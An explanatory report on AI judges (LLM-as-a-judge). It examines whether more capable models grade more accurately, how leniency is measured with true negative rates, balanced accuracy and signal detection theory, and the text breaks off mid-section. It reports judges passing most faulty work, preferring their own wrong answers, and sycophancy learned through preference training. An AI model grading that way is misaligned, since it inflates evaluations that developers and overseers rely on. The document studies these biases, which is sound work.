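# Does greater model capability make a better evaluator? Capability, preference training and approval bias in AI judges

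## What is an AI judge, and why is the strongest model usually chosen for the job?

An AI judge is a language model that grades work by another language model or a person. It may score a piece of work, accept or reject it, or rank it against others. Researchers also call it an "LLM judge" (LLM stands for large language model), "grader", "autograder" or "validator", and they call the practice "LLM-as-a-judge". Developers use AI judges to compare models on leaderboards, to test products before release, and to produce the reward signal used to train other models.

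AI judges exist because code and human graders both have drawbacks. Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, sorts graders into code, models and people. Code is fast and reproducible, but it fails valid answers that take an unexpected form. Human experts set the standard, but they are slow. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), experts took an estimated 200 person-hours to check feedback from five language models on 366 faulty student programs. An AI judge can read free text as a person does, at a fraction of the cost, though the Anthropic guide adds that it needs calibration against human graders.

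### What a judge receives and returns

Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the operation as

E ← P(x ⊕ C)

where x is the work under examination, C is the context around it (instructions, criteria, any earlier conversation), ⊕ joins the two into one prompt, P is the language model and E is the evaluation that comes out. The formula contains no special machinery for judging. Some researchers do train models specifically to grade, but an ordinary chat model becomes a judge as soon as someone gives it a prompt that asks for a verdict.

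An invented example shows the main formats. A newspaper article reports that a town council has voted to close the public library on Saturdays. A model summarises the article in one sentence: "The council has voted to close the public library." The summary reads well but gets the main fact wrong, because the vote was to close the library only on Saturdays.

If the developer wants a score, they give the judge the article, the summary and a scale. In one template that Gu and colleagues reproduce, the judge gives marks from 1 to 5 on four qualities that the user specifies. A good judge might give this summary 5 for fluency and 1 for accuracy. If the developer wants an accept or reject verdict, they ask whether the article supports the sentence, and the correct answer here is no. For a comparison, the developer adds a second summary, such as "The library will no longer open on Saturdays, the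 council has decided", and the judge picks the better one. Repeated comparisons yield a ranking, but ten summaries make 45 pairs, and the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of summaries.

OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices*, an undated guide for developers, recommends comparisons or pass/fail verdicts as more reliable than open-ended scoring. RAND's *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* points out that a comparison is of limited use where only one response exists, as is normal when checking a single report or program. Comparisons can also hide a judge's leniency, which shows up in scores and in accept or reject verdicts. Unless the prompt offers "both bad" as an answer, a comparison between two bad summaries still produces a winner, so the developer can't tell from it how low the judge's standard is.

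The judge may also receive a rubric, which sets out what earns or loses marks, or an answer key. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) uses about the easiest arrangement possible, in which the judge checks answers to trivia questions against a list of accepted answers and replies only "correct" or "incorrect". The job is harder when the judge has only the task and the output, because it must supply all the knowledge itself. One of the judge prompts that *JudgeBench* (2024) tests makes this explicit by having the model write its own answer before it looks for faults in anyone else's.

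### The argument for the strongest model

The strongest model is usually chosen because finding an error is thought to take the same knowledge as avoiding one, so a model that is better at solving problems should also be better at checking solutions. On this reasoning, a judge must understand an article to notice that a summary of it has dropped the words "on Saturdays". It must also follow a proof to find the false step, and if it could not have solved the problem itself, it must rely mostly on how the solution looks.

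Evaluations usually rest on an implicit assumption that a model that can solve a complex problem can also judge a solution to it, according to *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026). *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) observes that researchers often pick a judge by how well it produces answers or by its leaderboard rank, the two everyday measures of capability. OpenAI's guide advises developers to "use the most capable model to grade if you can", and gives as its example o3, which newer models have long since overtaken. Strong models influence the choice of judge even when the strongest is too expensive to use. *CapTrack* (2026), a study of what models forget in later training, took the close agreement between two frontier models, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, as its reference for good judging, then used the much cheaper GPT-4o-mini because its scores tracked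 theirs. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) describes relying on a single judge as common in public leaderboards and internal evaluations.

The argument has some support. Even in the easy trivia setting, Thakur and colleagues found that only the best and largest of their thirteen judges came reasonably close to human verdicts. But the argument has a gap that was visible from the start: a judge may have the knowledge it needs and still not use it.

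Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, found this gap when they asked GPT-4, then the strongest model, to grade elementary mathematics. They used ten questions and showed each pair of answers in both orders, for twenty verdicts. In 14 of them, GPT-4 was misled by the wrong answers it was shown and marked one as right, even on some problems it solved easily when asked separately. Telling GPT-4 to work out the solution before grading cut the failures to 6. Having it solve the problem in a separate session, without seeing the candidate answers, and then giving it that solution as an answer key cut them to 3. The sample is small and GPT-4 is now an old model, but its mathematical ability was the same in all three conditions, so the difference came from how it checked the answers. Lin and colleagues later compared answering and judging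 across eleven models and 21 tasks, and found the two abilities only weakly correlated below the level of whole datasets.

### GPT-4 and the 80 per cent figure

The same paper by Zheng and colleagues did more than any other to establish AI judges, because of a different result. The team wrote MT-bench, a set of 80 two-part questions on subjects from roleplay to coding, and collected answers from six models. They then asked GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, which of two answers was better. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human verdict 85% of the time, while two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures fell to 66% and 63%. Votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares anonymous chatbots, gave similar results.

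This was a striking result in 2023, and OpenAI's guide still repeats the claim of over 80% agreement almost word for word, with GPT-4.1 in place of GPT-4.

The figure measures only how well the judge agreed with human preferences, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they combined accuracy, relevance and creativity into one verdict. A judge can match those preferences well while missing factual errors that the human voters also missed. Much of the agreement also came from easy cases. Agreement rose from about 70% when the two competing models were close in quality to nearly 100% when one was far better.

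The figure also does little to separate stronger judges from weaker ones. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 judges on MT-bench, including several frontier models from early 2026. All of them scored between 79% and 85%, no higher than GPT-4 three years earlier. This is probably because people disagree with each other on these questions, which limits how high even a perfect judge could score. Norman and colleagues estimate that 85% agreement on this test corresponds to only about 0.48 after correcting for chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

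### How preference training works

According to Zheng and colleagues, one reason to expect GPT-4 to judge as people do is that such models are often trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and so "already exhibit strong human alignment". RLHF is the best-known form of preference training, and it works in three steps.

People first compare responses. A worker reads a request with two candidate replies and marks the better one, and the developer collects many thousands of such pairs. Next, a second model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. It gives each reply a number r, and training adjusts the numbers until the gap between them matches how often people chose one reply over the other. In the standard formulation the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B is

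P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

so that equal scores mean an even chance, and a large lead for A means near certainty. In the last step the language model writes fresh replies, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model toward replies that score well, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it began.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) doesn't use a separate reward model. It trains the model directly on the pairs, making the chosen reply more probable and the rejected one less probable, relative to a frozen copy of the model from before this training. Both methods learn from the same information about which reply somebody liked better.

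Preference training can teach a model to be clear, relevant and polite, but it can also teach it whatever else wins approval. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) used three AI graders to look for inappropriate agreement with the user in response pairs from Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF, two widely used collections of human comparisons. The graders flagged between 31% and 42% of the responses, depending on the grader. AI judges clearly differ in where they draw the line, but even the lowest figure means the data contain a good deal of undue agreement. Zheng and colleagues offered training on human approval as a qualification for judging, but it may also be a reason a judge approves too much.

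### Four faults that look alike

Suppose the judge gives the faulty library summary 4 out of 5. The developer cannot tell from the score alone what went wrong, because at least four faults could produce such a score.

The judge may have missed the error. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) describes a similar case, in which GPT-4o marked the written papers that several language models had produced for a Polish legal qualifying exam. Although GPT-4o had the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis, it marked every paper higher than the human examiners did and largely overlooked the legal and logical weaknesses they had listed. It also put a much worse paper only five points behind the best one.

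A judge may also notice an error and pass the work anyway. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar exam essay that never cites the legal provision central to the problem. Three AI judges all noted the omission in their written reasons, and gave the essay 5.5, 5.5 and 6. The human examiners gave it 1, 7 and 8. It is hard to call the AI judges' scores simply wrong, since the experts disagreed so widely over how heavily to penalize the omission. Mao and colleagues found a related pattern in school mathematics. They examined 64 solutions on which Gemini 3 Pro and the expert marker differed by two points or more. In 26 of them, the disagreement was over how severely to treat an error, and the model often gave partial credit that the rubric did not allow.

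Flattery of a user, which researchers call sycophancy, is another distinct behaviour. It requires someone to please, as when the person who wrote the library summary asks a chatbot for its opinion and the chatbot calls it excellent. A judge grading a thousand anonymous summaries has no such person in the conversation. A general readiness to affirm may carry over from chat to grading, but a high rate of flattery in chat does not by itself establish a high rate of false approval in grading.

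Finally, the judge may have favoured the summary because a model like itself wrote it, a bias called self-preference. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) compared feedback from teaching assistants and from a language model, and reports that the AI judge rated the machine's feedback higher than human raters did, and the assistants' feedback lower. General leniency doesn't explain this, because it would have raised both ratings. The comparison also doesn't show whether the judge favoured its own writing or machine writing of any kind. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues had noticed hints of self-preference when GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than humans did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher. But GPT-3.5 did not favour its own answers, and the researchers drew no firm conclusion from so little data.

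The faults need different fixes. A more capable model may well catch an error that a weaker one missed, but it will not necessarily penalize the error more heavily once it finds it, and it may favor its own writing just as much.

### Accuracy, leniency and cause

The question of whether greater capability makes a better evaluator therefore breaks into three. The first is whether more capable models are more accurate at telling good work from bad. The second is about leniency, meaning how good a piece of work must be before the judge approves it. Two judges could rank a hundred summaries identically and still approve different numbers of them, because one accepts scores of 3 and above and the other only 4 and above. *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), which had twelve AI agents grade one another, found that the agents that earned higher marks tended to give lower ones (a correlation of −0.685), but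 it cautions that this does not make the stricter judges more accurate.

If capable models do approve too much, preference training is an obvious possible cause, since the companies that build the most capable models also tune them heavily on human approval. A frontier model therefore usually has both high capability and heavy preference training, so a plain comparison between strong and weak judges cannot show which of the two is responsible.

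## How is leniency measured, and how can a judge look accurate while missing most errors?

To measure leniency, a researcher needs outputs already known to be valid or invalid, usually from expert labels. The judge evaluates the same outputs, and the researcher counts its mistakes separately for the valid and invalid ones. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of valid outputs that the judge accepts, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of invalid outputs that it rejects. A judge that accepts everything has a TPR of 1 and a TNR of 0.

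Papers don't all use these names the same way. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a model fails, so it counts a failure as the "positive" case, and the two rates swap names.

### Why overall accuracy can mislead

Suppose a developer has 4,000 article summaries, of which 3,700 are faithful and 300 contain a factual error. The judge has a TPR of 0.96 and a TNR of 0.25. Jain and colleagues report similar results for feedback on student programs, but they give these values as bounds for most of a pool of fourteen judges, not as the scores of any single judge.

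This judge accepts 3,552 of the faithful summaries and rejects 75 of the faulty ones, so it is right 3,627 times out of 4,000, an accuracy of 90.7%. Yet it accepts 225 of the 300 faulty summaries. A judge that approved everything without reading it would be right 92.5% of the time. Screening only slightly reduces the share of faulty summaries, from 7.5% of the original set to 6.0% of those accepted, and about two thirds of the summaries the judge rejects are faithful.

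Accuracy is misleading here because errors are rare, so a judge's performance on them barely affects the total. With these two rates, the judge would be more accurate than approving every summary only if more than about 14% of the summaries were faulty. The F1 score, another common measure, has a similar weakness. It combines the share of accepted outputs that are valid with the share of valid outputs that the judge accepts, so it ignores correct rejections. The judge's F1 score is 0.95 out of 1.

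*UDHRBench* (Raad, Morssy and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case. Experts labeled chatbot answers acceptable if they were consistent with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and unacceptable if they were not. Several models then judged the same answers, including Fanar, Qatar's national language model. With detailed instructions, Fanar accepted 99% of the acceptable answers but caught only 110 of the 428 unacceptable ones (26%). Its weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores for the two labels in proportion to the number of answers with each label, was still 0.82. These figures exclude the answers that Fanar's safety filter refused to judge, which were disproportionately unacceptable ones.

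A simple remedy is balanced accuracy, the average of the two rates:

balanced accuracy = (TPR + TNR) / 2

Approving everything earns only 50% on balanced accuracy, and the judge in the example gets 60.5%. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should use this measure to choose judges. It describes two judges that screened 1,000 responses, 8.3% of which broke a safety rule. The first judge caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the safe responses, while the second caught 57% and cleared 92%. The second judge has the higher plain accuracy, at 90% to the first's 85%, but its balanced accuracy is lower, at 75% to 81%.

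Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. Choosing by balanced accuracy selected the judge that was best at ranking models 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for plain accuracy. The simulated judges had rates drawn evenly between 0 and 1, which real judges probably don't, so the size of the advantage is only a rough guide. Balanced accuracy also gives the two rates equal weight, but a developer may care more about one of them. In a safety check, for instance, a missed violation may do far more harm than a false alarm.

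### How leniency distorts scores

In everyday use there are no expert labels, and the developer sees only how often the judge approves. Jain and colleagues write the approval rate, P, as

P = g·TPR + (1 − g)(1 − TNR)

where g is the true share of valid outputs. The first term counts the valid outputs that the judge accepts, and the second counts the invalid ones that slip through.

Suppose the same judge grades two summarising systems, one right 93% of the time and the other 60%. It approves 94.5% of the first system's outputs and 87.6% of the second's, so a 33-point gap in accuracy shrinks to a gap of about 7 points in approval.

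Collot and colleagues show that the difference a judge reports between two systems is the true difference multiplied by TPR + TNR − 1, known as Youden's J. Here J is 0.21. A system that got every summary wrong would still receive 75% approval, and a perfect system would receive 96%, so approval rates can differ by at most 21 percentage points.

A compressed gap is also easier to mistake for chance. With 100 summaries from each system, the true difference of 33 points is about six standard errors, too large to attribute to chance. The 7-point difference in approval is less than two standard errors.

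The formula assumes that the judge has the same TPR and TNR for both systems, which Jain and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption. The weaker system's errors might be harder to spot. If the judge caught only 10% of them, instead of 25%, that system's approval rate would rise to 93.6%, less than a point behind the much better system. A judge that favours output from its own model family could distort the comparison in the same way.

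### Separating discrimination from the bar

The two rates still don't separate skill from strictness, because a judge can raise its TNR either by getting better at recognising errors or by rejecting more answers of every kind. Signal detection theory, developed to study human perception, can separate the two.

The theory treats the judge as forming an impression of each output, which can be placed on a single scale from bad to good. Valid outputs make a better impression on average, but the two groups overlap. In the simplest version, the impressions in each group follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and the two curves are equally wide. The judge sets a bar somewhere on the scale and accepts everything above it. Two numbers then describe its behaviour, and *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas, which for a judge become

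d′ = z(TPR) − z(1 − TNR)

c = −[z(TPR) + z(1 − TNR)] / 2

The function z is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It converts a share into a number of standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.75) is 0.67 and z(0.96) is 1.75. Shares below 0.5 give negative values. 1 − TNR is the share of invalid outputs that the judge accepts.

The first number, d′ (pronounced "d prime"), measures discrimination. It is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations, and it is zero for a judge that can't tell good work from bad. The criterion, c, measures leniency as the position of the bar relative to the midpoint between the curves. When c is zero, the judge makes the same proportion of mistakes on good and bad work. A negative value means a low bar and a lenient judge, and a positive value means a strict one.

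For the judge in the example, d′ is 1.75 − 0.67 = 1.08, and c is −(1.75 + 0.67)/2 = −1.21. Jain and colleagues report a TPR of 0.838 and a TNR of 0.535 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stricter judge.

| | Lenient judge | Stricter judge |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | 0.96 | 0.838 |
| TNR | 0.25 | 0.535 |
| Accuracy when 92.5% of outputs are valid | 90.7% | 81.5% |
| Balanced accuracy | 60.5% | 68.7% |
| Discrimination, d′ | 1.08 | 1.07 |
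| Criterion, c | −1.21 | −0.45 |

The stricter judge catches more than twice as many errors, but it also rejects about 16% of the valid outputs, compared with 4% for the lenient judge. Their d′ values are almost the same, so on this reading the judges differ in where they set the threshold and hardly at all in how well they tell good work from bad. If the lenient judge moved its threshold to the midpoint, it would accept about 70% of valid outputs and reject about 70% of invalid ones, and its balanced accuracy would overtake the stricter judge's. Balanced accuracy therefore doesn't isolate discrimination either, because it also rises when a judge's threshold moves closer to the midpoint.

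A judge can also become more lenient while its discrimination stays roughly the same. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, asked 14 models to judge the same answers to questions about images with and without a plausible explanation attached. With an explanation, the judges rejected between 12.5 and 13.8 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers. They also rejected about 11 points fewer of the correct ones, which offset most of the added errors, so overall accuracy fell by less than two points. On average c dropped by about 0.4, while d′ showed no clear change. The test contained 96 wrong answers and 84 correct ones, so accuracy can hide a large shift toward approval even when the examples are nearly balanced.

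The near-tie between the lenient and stricter judges depends on the two bell curves being equally wide. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested this assumption on three small models, using the probability each model assigned to its own answers to factual questions. The curve for correct answers was wider than the curve for incorrect ones in every condition. Those models weren't judging anyone else's work, but a similar pattern in AI judges would change the comparison. If the curve for invalid work were 0.8 times as wide as the curve for valid work, a ratio Cacioli gives as typical of human recognition memory, a version of d′ that allows for unequal widths would be about 1.34 for the lenient judge and 1.17 for the stricter one. The lenient judge would then be better at telling valid work from invalid work.

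A single pair of rates can't show which assumption is right. Graded scores can help, because a researcher can vary the pass mark and see how TPR and TNR change together.

### Other measures of leniency

When a judge gives marks instead of accept or reject verdicts, researchers often report the mean offset, the average of the judge's mark minus the expert's. A positive offset suggests leniency. But errors in opposite directions cancel, so a judge that gives weak essays two marks too many and strong essays two marks too few can have an offset of zero.

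The offset also depends on the quality of the work. The lenient judge overstates the 93% system by only 1.5 points but the 60% system by 27.6, although it applies the same standards to both. Thakur and colleagues found a similar pattern in their trivia test. Mistral 7B, a small model, scored one chatbot 13 points above the human graders' 56%, but scored GPT-4 Turbo less than 5 points above their 91.5%. They also found that judges could agree with humans on more than 90% of individual answers and still give a model a total score more than 10 points away from the humans' score.

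Thakur and colleagues proposed their own measure of leniency, written P₊. They assume that a judge reaches the right verdict with probability P_c and otherwise guesses, choosing "correct" with probability P₊. A value of 0.5 means the guesses are even-handed, and a value of 1 means that every guess is an approval. The judge accepts a valid output if it either knows the right verdict or makes a favourable guess, so TPR = P_c + (1 − P_c)P₊. It accepts an invalid output only through a favourable guess, so 1 − TNR = (1 − P_c)P₊. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

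P_c = TPR + TNR − 1

P₊ = (1 − TNR) / (1 − P_c)

P_c is the same quantity as Youden's J. The lenient judge's P₊ is 0.95, and the stricter judge's is 0.74.

P₊ describes which way a judge guesses, but not how often it guesses. Llama-3 70B had a P₊ of 0.90 in the trivia test, not far from the lenient judge's 0.95. But its P_c was 0.87, which implies it passed only about 12% of wrong answers, whereas the lenient judge passes 75%.

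The assumption of random guessing is also doubtful. In the same study, GPT-4 Turbo caught 98% of answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 34% of incomplete answers. Random guessing would have caught both kinds at about the same rate.

The Alignment Leniency Score, which Raad and colleagues introduced with their human rights test, looks only at borderline cases. Their experts had labelled some answers "partially aligned", because the answers upheld a right in some respects and undermined it in others. The researchers gave 711 of these to judges that could reply only "aligned" or "misaligned", then calculated

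Alignment Leniency Score = % judged aligned − % judged misaligned

The score runs from −100, when the judge rejects every borderline case, to +100, when it accepts them all. Fanar accepted 90.8% of them and scored +81.6. The score measures leniency fairly directly, which recall and agreement statistics don't. But a borderline case has no correct binary verdict, so the score doesn't measure errors. A judge could split the borderline cases evenly and still pass many clear violations. The score also depends on which answers the experts considered borderline, so the same score on two tests wouldn't necessarily mean the same leniency.

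### Why high scores don't prove leniency

An approval rate of 94.5% is not enough to determine how lenient a judge is. The lenient judge would approve 94.5% of outputs from a system that is right 93% of the time, a perfect judge would do the same for a system that is right 94.5% of the time, and a judge that approved 94.5% of outputs at random would do so for any system. The approval formula has three unknowns, g, TPR and TNR, and the judge's verdicts supply only P. Shen and colleagues therefore combine a large set of judge verdicts with a small set of outputs that people have also labelled.

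Adding more judges doesn't remove the need for human labels. Jain and colleagues had fourteen models judge one another's output, which gave 196 approval rates, and used these to try to estimate each model's quality and each judge's error rates together. Without any human labels, their estimates of quality were off by as much as 15.8 percentage points. The judges tended to share a bias toward leniency, and the estimates often reproduced it.

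The labelled set must also contain enough invalid outputs to estimate the TNR, the share of bad work the judge catches. If 7.5% of outputs are invalid, a random sample of 200 will contain about 15 invalid ones. For a judge with a true TNR of 0.25, an estimate from 15 cases has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so the developer could easily conclude that the judge catches 10% of errors, or 40%. The same sample gives a fairly precise estimate of the TPR, the share of good work the judge accepts, because it contains about 185 valid outputs.

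### What pairwise comparison leaves out

Comparing two outputs doesn't measure a judge's leniency, because the judge picks the one it scores higher, whether both, one or neither would pass its bar. Under the same equal-width assumption, the chance that a judge prefers a valid output to an invalid one is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, the inverse of z. The formula doesn't include the criterion c. The lenient and stricter judges would both choose correctly about 78% of the time, even though the lenient judge catches a quarter of errors and the stricter one catches more than half.

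This makes comparisons useful for measuring discrimination. They also avoid the problem of rare errors. Collot and colleagues note that the labels in paired data are balanced by construction, so plain accuracy works well there.

Rankings built from separate scores can also hide leniency if the judge is lenient towards every model. In the trivia test, Mistral 7B scored the nine models about ten points higher on average than the human graders did, yet it ranked them in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.98. A developer could have relied on it to pick the best model. With a pass mark of 75%, however, Mistral 7B would have passed five of the nine models, while the human graders would have passed two.

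## Do more capable models judge more accurately?

More capable models usually judge more accurately when the work has a right answer that someone can check. Models that solve more problems also tend to recognise more correct solutions. But the relation is loose. On some kinds of work, accuracy barely rises with capability, and a larger or newer version of a judge often grades no better than the one it replaces.

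### Better solvers are usually better judges

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) measured how well eleven models solved problems and judged solutions. The models came from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and had between 3 and 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model whose count is a rough measure of its size. (Names such as Qwen2.5-72B give the count in billions.) The tasks were 500 mathematics problems, 1,000 multiple-choice factual questions, and Python exercises whose solutions could be checked by running tests.

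Each judge saw its own answer beside one from another model, with neither model named, and said which was better or called a tie. The other answers came from seven models, ranging from a Llama with 1 billion parameters to GPT-4o. The researchers showed every pair in both orders. To measure judging accuracy, they counted only pairs in which exactly one answer was right, so the better answer didn't depend on style.

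Judging accuracy rose with solving accuracy on all three tasks. Across the eleven models, the correlation was 0.80 for mathematics, 0.71 for facts and 0.90 for code, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. The smallest Qwen2.5 model was about as accurate as a coin toss, scoring 54%, 47% and 49% on the three tasks, while the largest scored 92%, 78% and 77%. Larger models in that family were not always better judges, since the 7B model scored 83% on mathematics and the 14B model scored 74%.

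This design inflates strong judges' scores, however, because one of the two answers is always the judge's own. A strong model would score well by always choosing its own answer. When the other answer came from Mistral 7B, a much weaker model, Qwen2.5-72B picked the correct mathematics solution 98.8% of the time. But on the few problems that only Mistral had solved (at most six of the 500), Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answer every time, so always choosing its own answer would have been at least as accurate.

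When judges compare their own answers with those of GPT-4o, the strongest of the seven models, the advantage of a large judge shrinks or disappears. On questions of fact, Qwen2.5-72B chose correctly in 60% of these comparisons, while the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B did so in 76%. The small model hardly ever preferred its own answer to GPT-4o's, which was usually right.

This flaw probably makes the correlations overstate how much better strong models are at checking, but it doesn't fully explain them. *Variation in Verification* (2025) had every judge check answers from a range of models and scored the judges by balanced accuracy. Across all problems, the models that solved more also checked more accurately. The relation was close to linear, though less so for reasoning in ordinary language.

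This is compatible with the weak link between answering and judging that Lin and colleagues found below the level of whole datasets. A model that solves 90% of a test can be a better judge overall than one that solves 50%, even if its success on a particular problem is only weak evidence that it will judge that problem correctly.

### What happens when the judge gets the problem wrong

Chen and colleagues also examined the pairs in which the judge's own answer was wrong and the other model's was right. When the judge still chose its own answer, they called this harmful self-preference. Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answer in 86% of these pairs in mathematics, 73% on factual questions and 63% in code.

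In general, the better a model was at a task, the more often it preferred its own answer when that answer was wrong, most clearly in mathematics and factual questions. But stronger models were wrong less often, so most of their self-preference was still justified. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own solution in a mathematics pair with only one right answer, that solution was correct 97% of the time.

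The averages make the trend look more secure than it is. Llama-3.3-70B, a model of similar size, chose its own wrong mathematics answer in only 34% of cases. Some of the mathematics percentages are also based on only a handful of problems, because strong models seldom fail where weak ones succeed. The figures for the smallest judges are hard to interpret because some are difficult to reconcile. According to the paper's tables, Qwen2.5-3B preferred its own answer in fewer than 2% of all mathematics comparisons but in 57.5% of those where it alone was wrong.

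One would expect harmful self-preference if judges check work by solving the task themselves. Such a judge works out an answer, compares it with the candidate answer and approves if they match. When the judge's own answer is wrong, a correct candidate looks like a mistake. If one of two candidates is the judge's own earlier answer, solving the task again will usually reproduce that answer, including any error.

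A simple model shows what this method implies for a judge that accepts or rejects single answers. Let p be the chance that the judge solves the problem, and let s be the chance that a judge who fails makes the same mistake as the answer it is checking. If each problem has one right answer, and the judge's success doesn't depend on whether the submitted answer is right, then

TPR = p

TNR = 1 − (1 − p)s

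With p = 0.9 and s = 0.2, the judge accepts 90% of the correct answers and rejects 98% of the wrong ones. With p = 0.6, the figures fall to 60% and 92%. Accuracy rises with capability, consistent with the argument for using the strongest judge. But this judge errs mostly by rejecting good work, which is the opposite of approval bias. A judge that passes most bad work must be checking in some other way or making the same mistakes as the models it grades. Shared mistakes are quite possible, because when one model gets a problem wrong, another is more likely to get it wrong too.

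Chen and colleagues had the judges in these comparisons reply with a single letter, so the judges couldn't have worked through the problems in writing. Their preference may therefore rest on something less deliberate, such as familiarity with reasoning that resembles their own.

### Some work is easier to check than to do

How much solving ability a judge needs depends on the task. A Sudoku can take a long time to solve, but anyone can check a completed one by looking for repeated digits in each row, column and box. The obvious way to check the product of two large matrices is to multiply them again. A judge who doesn't know the capital of Kazakhstan can't tell whether an answer is right.

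*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models generally checked solutions more accurately on tasks that they also solved more accurately. But they checked Sudoku, 3SAT (a type of logic puzzle) and two sets of mathematics problems more accurately than their solving would have predicted. For matrix multiplication and factual recall, the paper concludes that checking takes essentially the same knowledge as solving.

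In clinical reasoning, *Compartmentalised Agentic Reasoning for Clinical NLI* (2025) reports that models often judged more than 70% of answers correctly on tasks where they solved fewer than half. This is some evidence that models can judge answers better than they can solve problems, but raw accuracy can overstate a judge's ability. If only 30% of the answers are right, a judge that rejects everything is correct 70% of the time. The same paper found checking accuracy of 98% to 100% for one type of clinical question and only 20% to 60% for another, so the advantage isn't general even within medicine.

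The library summary from earlier is fairly easy to check because the judge has the article in front of it. Checking a report that draws on fifty sources, most of which the judge can't see, is much closer to factual recall, so the case for a more capable judge is stronger.

### Reasoning before the verdict

The same model can also become a more accurate judge. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested three small Qwen3 models that can either answer at once or write out their reasoning first. The judges compared pairs of responses from RewardBench, a collection of human-labelled comparisons, and saw each pair in both orders.

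For the largest of the three models, with 4 billion parameters, reasoning raised average accuracy by about 10.5 points. Accuracy rose from 77% to 96% on mathematics, code and similar reasoning tasks, and from 60% to 79% on difficult chat comparisons, but by only one point on ordinary chat, where the judge already scored 95%. Reasoning used less than twice the computation of a direct verdict. Putting seven worked examples in the prompt used about eight times as much and added only 4.5 points.

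The comparison is useful because each model's parameters, and therefore its knowledge, stayed the same. With reasoning, the 1.7B model scored 87% on the reasoning tasks, ten points higher than the 4B model without reasoning. Similarly, Zheng and colleagues found early on that GPT-4 graded elementary mathematics much better when it worked out the solution first.

Safety was an exception. The 4B judge scored 88% on safety comparisons with reasoning, but 95% with a direct verdict and a detailed rubric. Jayarao and colleagues suggest this is probably because safety grading depends on following a specific policy. A judge can't work out by general reasoning which refusals are excessive under a particular policy.

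Reasoning also made judges less likely to choose their own wrong answers in the tests by Chen and colleagues. Without it, Qwen2.5-32B chose its own wrong answer in 71% of the relevant mathematics cases, and brief reasoning cut this to 56%. A model built on the same base but trained for long reasoning chose its own in 35%. The three figures were 50%, 30% and 5% for code, and 76%, 57% and 56% for facts. The weaker effect on facts makes sense, because writing out the steps can expose an arithmetic error or a bug but can't supply a fact that the model never learned. The long-reasoning models also had different training and got different problems wrong, so comparing them with the other models doesn't isolate the effect of longer reasoning.

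Every judge in the RewardBench test had 4 billion parameters or fewer. Frontier judges may gain less from reasoning, particularly on comparisons they already get right.

### Stronger judges are steadier

A good judge should also give the same verdict when only the wording or layout of the question changes. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked five models to mark responses from 1 to 5, then changed details that shouldn't matter, for example by listing the marks from 5 down to 1 or replacing the digits with letters or Roman numerals.

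On one benchmark, reversing the list changed 24% of GPT-4o's marks, 29% of Qwen3-32B's and 46% of Qwen3-8B's. Most of the changes were probably by a single point, since Qwen3-8B's marks shifted by about half a point on average. But on another benchmark, using Roman numerals changed more of Qwen3-32B's marks (52%) than of the smaller Qwen3-8B's (40%).

Adding a model answer worth full marks produced a different pattern, changing 46% of GPT-4o's marks on the first benchmark and 36% of Qwen3-8B's. But a model answer gives the judge new information, and it brought GPT-4o's marks closer to those of human graders. The stronger judge may have changed more marks because it made better use of that information.

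A judge can be steady but inaccurate if it repeats the same mistake under every layout. On the first benchmark, with the original layout, the rank correlation with human marks was 0.57 for GPT-4o and 0.51 for Qwen3-8B. The two models differed much less on this measure than in steadiness.

### Does a larger or newer judge grade better?

Developers usually choose a new judge by moving to a larger model or a newer release, and rarely by measuring how well it solves their task. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested both kinds of upgrade. They compared four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model, from M2 to M2.7. They also ran two models from other families, GLM-5.1 and mimo-v2-pro, for reference.

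The judges worked through four sets of examples. LLMBar contains 419 pairs of responses that are deliberately hard to judge, and tests whether a judge can tell which response followed the instructions. PandaLM and a sample from Chatbot Arena contain broader comparisons and use human preferences as the standard. In Judge's Verdict, judges give answers to technical questions one of three grades.

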